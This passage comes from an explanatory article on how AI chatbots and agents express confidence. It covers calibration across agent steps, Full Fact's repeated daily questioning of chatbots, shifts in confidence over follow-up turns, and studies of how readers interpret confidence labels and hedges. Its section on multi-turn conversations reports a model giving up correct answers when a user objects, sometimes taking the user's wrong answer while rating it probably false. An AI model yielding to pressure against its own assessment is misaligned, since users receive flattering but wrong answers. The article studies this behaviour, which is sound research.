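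A low overall calibration error can hide underconfidence at some steps and overconfidence at others. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles in at most six steps, and its TC-ECE was 0.125. Its average confidence was 17 percentage points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. The success rate fell from 66% over all runs to 13% among the 15 runs that reached the sixth step. The gaps imply that average confidence fell only from about 49% to 45%, so the agent barely accounted for the lower success rate of long searches.

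Recalibrating all the replies together reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap at each stage with its sign, along with the number of runs still in progress.

They also compare the agent's confidence with a simple predictor that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken so far. This predictor must not use the run's total length, because it isn't available during the run and may reveal the outcome.

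| Agent and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, recalibrated | TC-ECE, step count | AUROC, stated | AUROC, recalibrated | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | below 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, where each run could last up to 50 steps, counting steps predicted success much better than asking the agent did. Llama's confidence was worse than chance because it rose as runs went on, while the longest runs usually failed. Recalibration turned it into a nearly constant 11%. The agent completed 32% of its tasks, but successful runs tended to be shorter, so only 11% of its replies came from them. The recalibrated confidence matched that share and so had almost no calibration error, but, as with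 the chatbots on SimpleQA, it barely helped distinguish successes from failures.

Using a stronger model didn't remove the overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 72% of the same HotpotQA questions, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Its confidence ranked the runs better than the step count did, but the step count was uninformative because nearly all its runs were short. Each agent and task therefore needs its own test of whether the agent's confidence adds anything.

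The two kinds of confidence can also be wrong in opposite directions, so testing one reveals little about the other. Late in the ALFWorld runs, both agents were too doubtful about their individual steps and far too sure of completing the task.

A useful warning also has to come early. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, both agents stated about 85% confidence in the action. They later recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in 10% or fewer, largely because they had used too many steps.

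Deciding whether to interrupt an agent requires knowing how easily a mistake could be undone, as well as having an accurate probability of failure. The same probability can justify interrupting an agent before it sends an email but not before it opens a file. Faithfulness is also harder to test in agents, because a run that sends messages or deletes files changes the conditions for the next one. If the confidence score determines when the agent stops, testers should switch that rule off during the test or correct for it, because otherwise they won't see the steps the agent would have taken after stopping.

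## Tests of live chatbots and of the people who read them

The laboratory procedure begins by fixing the configuration. Outsiders can't do this with a live chatbot, because the company may change the weights, system prompt or search tools at any time. Conversations also continue after the first answer, and readers may not understand the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty as the developer intended.

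### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact is an independent fact-checking charity in the United Kingdom. For ten weeks in 2026, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents the first results, which use five criteria:

- Factuality: the answer makes accurate claims and represents the evidence correctly.
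- Transparency: the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratically important questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

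Expressed uncertainty is only one part of the transparency criterion, and none of the five criteria measures whether a chatbot is right more often when it sounds surer. A chatbot that added a caveat to every answer could score well on communicating uncertainty without helping anyone find its errors.

Full Fact's staff annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, the repeated answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current. Where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere.

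That last fault is hard to express as a percentage. If an answer is right for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland, no single confidence level suits both. A caveat about where the rule applies would be more useful.

A set of 22 questions is enough to show that a fault exists, since one clear contradiction proves that a chatbot can contradict itself, but it is much too small to measure how common errors are. Even if a chatbot answered all 22 correctly, and they were a random sample of what people ask, its true error rate could be as high as 13% (at the 95% confidence level). Asking them daily for ten weeks could produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but 70 answers to one question are little help in predicting how it would answer any other. A calibration test that sorted the 22 questions into ten bands of confidence would have about two in each.

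The choice of questions matters too. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes an earlier trial in which the chatbots made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims. Full Fact had also reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found that the chatbots routinely misrepresented news in every language tested. The study's companion toolkit lists "over-confident tone" among the faults. Full Fact's test is far smaller, but it repeats the same questions every day, which makes changes over time easier to see.

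### Why calibration can expire

If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the difference may be due to random sampling, which doesn't by itself worsen calibration.

A change to the product can make an earlier correction to the chatbot's confidence inaccurate. Suppose that in the first week, answers with a raw confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, so the developer fits a rule that replaces 90% with 70%. If an update in the fifth week makes those answers right 85% of the time, the same rule leaves the chatbot 15 points underconfident. The update doesn't need to involve any training. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about UK government services and found that putting examples in the prompt made answers shorter and less accurate. It also found extremely high variance in every model it tested.

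The facts can also change. If a benefit rate rises on Monday and the chatbot still gives Sunday's figure, its answer becomes wrong even though neither the answer nor its confidence has changed.

Daily questioning gives some clues about the cause of a chatbot's errors. Errors scattered over the ten weeks suggest chance, while a lasting switch in answers on one date suggests an update, a new search result or a change in the facts. After a lasting switch, the developer needs newly graded answers to recheck the calibration, and may also need to correct old grades if the right answer has changed.

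### Confidence over several turns of conversation

Confidence can also change from one message to the next while the product stays the same. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured four confidence signals in the same conversations, before and after the user replied to the model's answer:

- stated confidence, as a number;
- token probability, averaged over the answer so that long answers aren't penalised;
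- a probe of the model's internal states, trained to predict whether first answers were right and then left unchanged;
- Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false check of the model's own answer.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open chatbot, answered 200 trivia questions and initially got 59.5% right. The user then asked again, agreed, or disagreed and gave a wrong or right answer. The last four columns of the table show the average change in each signal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

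| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | True-or-false check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disagrees, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disagrees, gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

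When the user just asked again, accuracy hardly changed, but stated confidence fell while token probability and the probe's score rose. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points, but stated confidence still fell. The model appeared to abandon 15 right answers in that case, but most of these were grading errors. An objection with no alternative answer did more harm than a wrong suggestion made in the same challenging tone. After "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones, which left its accuracy at 30%.

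The usual measures of calibration and discrimination moved in different directions too. These are the results before and after the user argued for a wrong answer:

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| True-or-false check | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

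The probe had the lowest ECE on first answers, so anyone who tested only those would have preferred it. After one objection from the user, the true-or-false check was better on both measures. Stated confidence seems to have improved, and it became better at ranking the answers, but Tran doesn't consider it fixed because it was still about 0.3 too low on average.

When the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, its score on the true-or-false check fell by 0.85. It had adopted the user's suggestion while rating it as probably false. A developer could use such a fall as a warning that the chatbot has given in to pressure.

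The probe had a different weakness, as it appeared to track whether the model was keeping its answer more than whether the answer was true. After the user asked again, its reading rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong, and by 0.32 when Tran repeated the test on questions the probe had not seen in training. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on unseen questions, but the result did not hold up on four other models. The fall in stated confidence was also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four replies.

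When offered the chance to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B did so on 94% of the 81 questions it had still got wrong when asked again, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. Starting a new chat fixed none of the 81 errors.

Tran tested only open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and only on short answers, so larger chatbots may behave differently. The calibration figures cover one model and one kind of reply. Tran registered two hypotheses before the first experiment, and both failed. The comparison of signals was exploratory. Still, the results are a good reason to include follow-up messages in a calibration test and to report the figures for each turn separately.

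### What readers think confidence means

Even a well-calibrated signal helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) began *When Should I Trust This?* by interviewing eight US chatbot users, all under 30. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

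Suppose a chatbot states 85% confidence in each of 100 answers and 85 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. A reader who takes 85% as a probability will expect about 15 errors and may check the important answers, but a reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked them will accept all 15 wrong answers. The calibration score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how readers respond.

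The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Most thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure, especially about health (79%), law (77%) and money (72%). About 95% checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking for other information online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was among the least common methods.

#### An experiment with 5,151 people

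In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared with no indicator or with one of five: a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources together with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high or low confidence at random, so the confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

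Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Marking an answer as high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same difference as between wrong answers (3.62) and right ones (3.77). Even low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale. Interviewees had mostly preferred percentages because they seemed precise, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any indicator.

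Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is weak evidence against the indicators, because confidence adds nothing about an answer once the reader knows whether it is right. The small effect before participants were told is stronger evidence that these designs did little.

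Confidence did affect how much people's trust changed. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Confident errors caused the steepest falls, perhaps partly because high confidence had raised expectations. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable for this reason. They also suggest that indicators worked less well on medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

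Participants judged a single static screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the indicator. People who have to act on an answer may pay more attention.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

An earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), did require decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most could also see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One group saw these answers without hedges. For two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

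| Group | Agreed with the system | Final answers right | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No access to the system | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People without the system did best, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time.

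Within each group, however, impersonal hedges made a bigger difference than first-person ones when the system was wrong. Compared with unhedged answers, impersonal hedges raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 32.8% to 48.0%. First-person hedges raised it only from 43.6% to 52.0%, because that group was already more cautious about unhedged answers. When participants saw no hedges at all, the figure was 33.0%. First-person hedges seem to have made people doubt the system as a whole, whereas impersonal ones mainly affected the answer they were attached to. This fits participants' explanations, in which 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

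The second effect is more useful for calibrated confidence, since a warning on one answer should not change how people treat the others. But it also came with a larger loss of accuracy when the system was right. An impersonal hedge reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% in those cases, and a first-person hedge reduced it from 92.2% to 89.2%. The deliberately conservative indicator that Warren and colleagues suggest would cause this loss more often.

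These figures allow a rough estimate of when random hedging helps. If a system is right with probability p, adding a hedge changes readers' accuracy, in percentage points, by

first-person: 8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

impersonal: 15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

Random hedges would do more good than harm only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time for first-person hedges, or 57% for impersonal ones. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could still help in a much more accurate system, so distinguishing wrong answers from right ones becomes more valuable as the system improves. These estimates are approximate because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and people might rely on a better system differently.

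Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues both assigned confidence without regard to whether the answers were correct. This isolated people's reactions to expressed confidence, but it means that neither experiment shows how much accurate confidence would help. A developer could test this by showing one group the chatbot's real answers with its real confidence and another group the same answers without it, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right answers it rejects.
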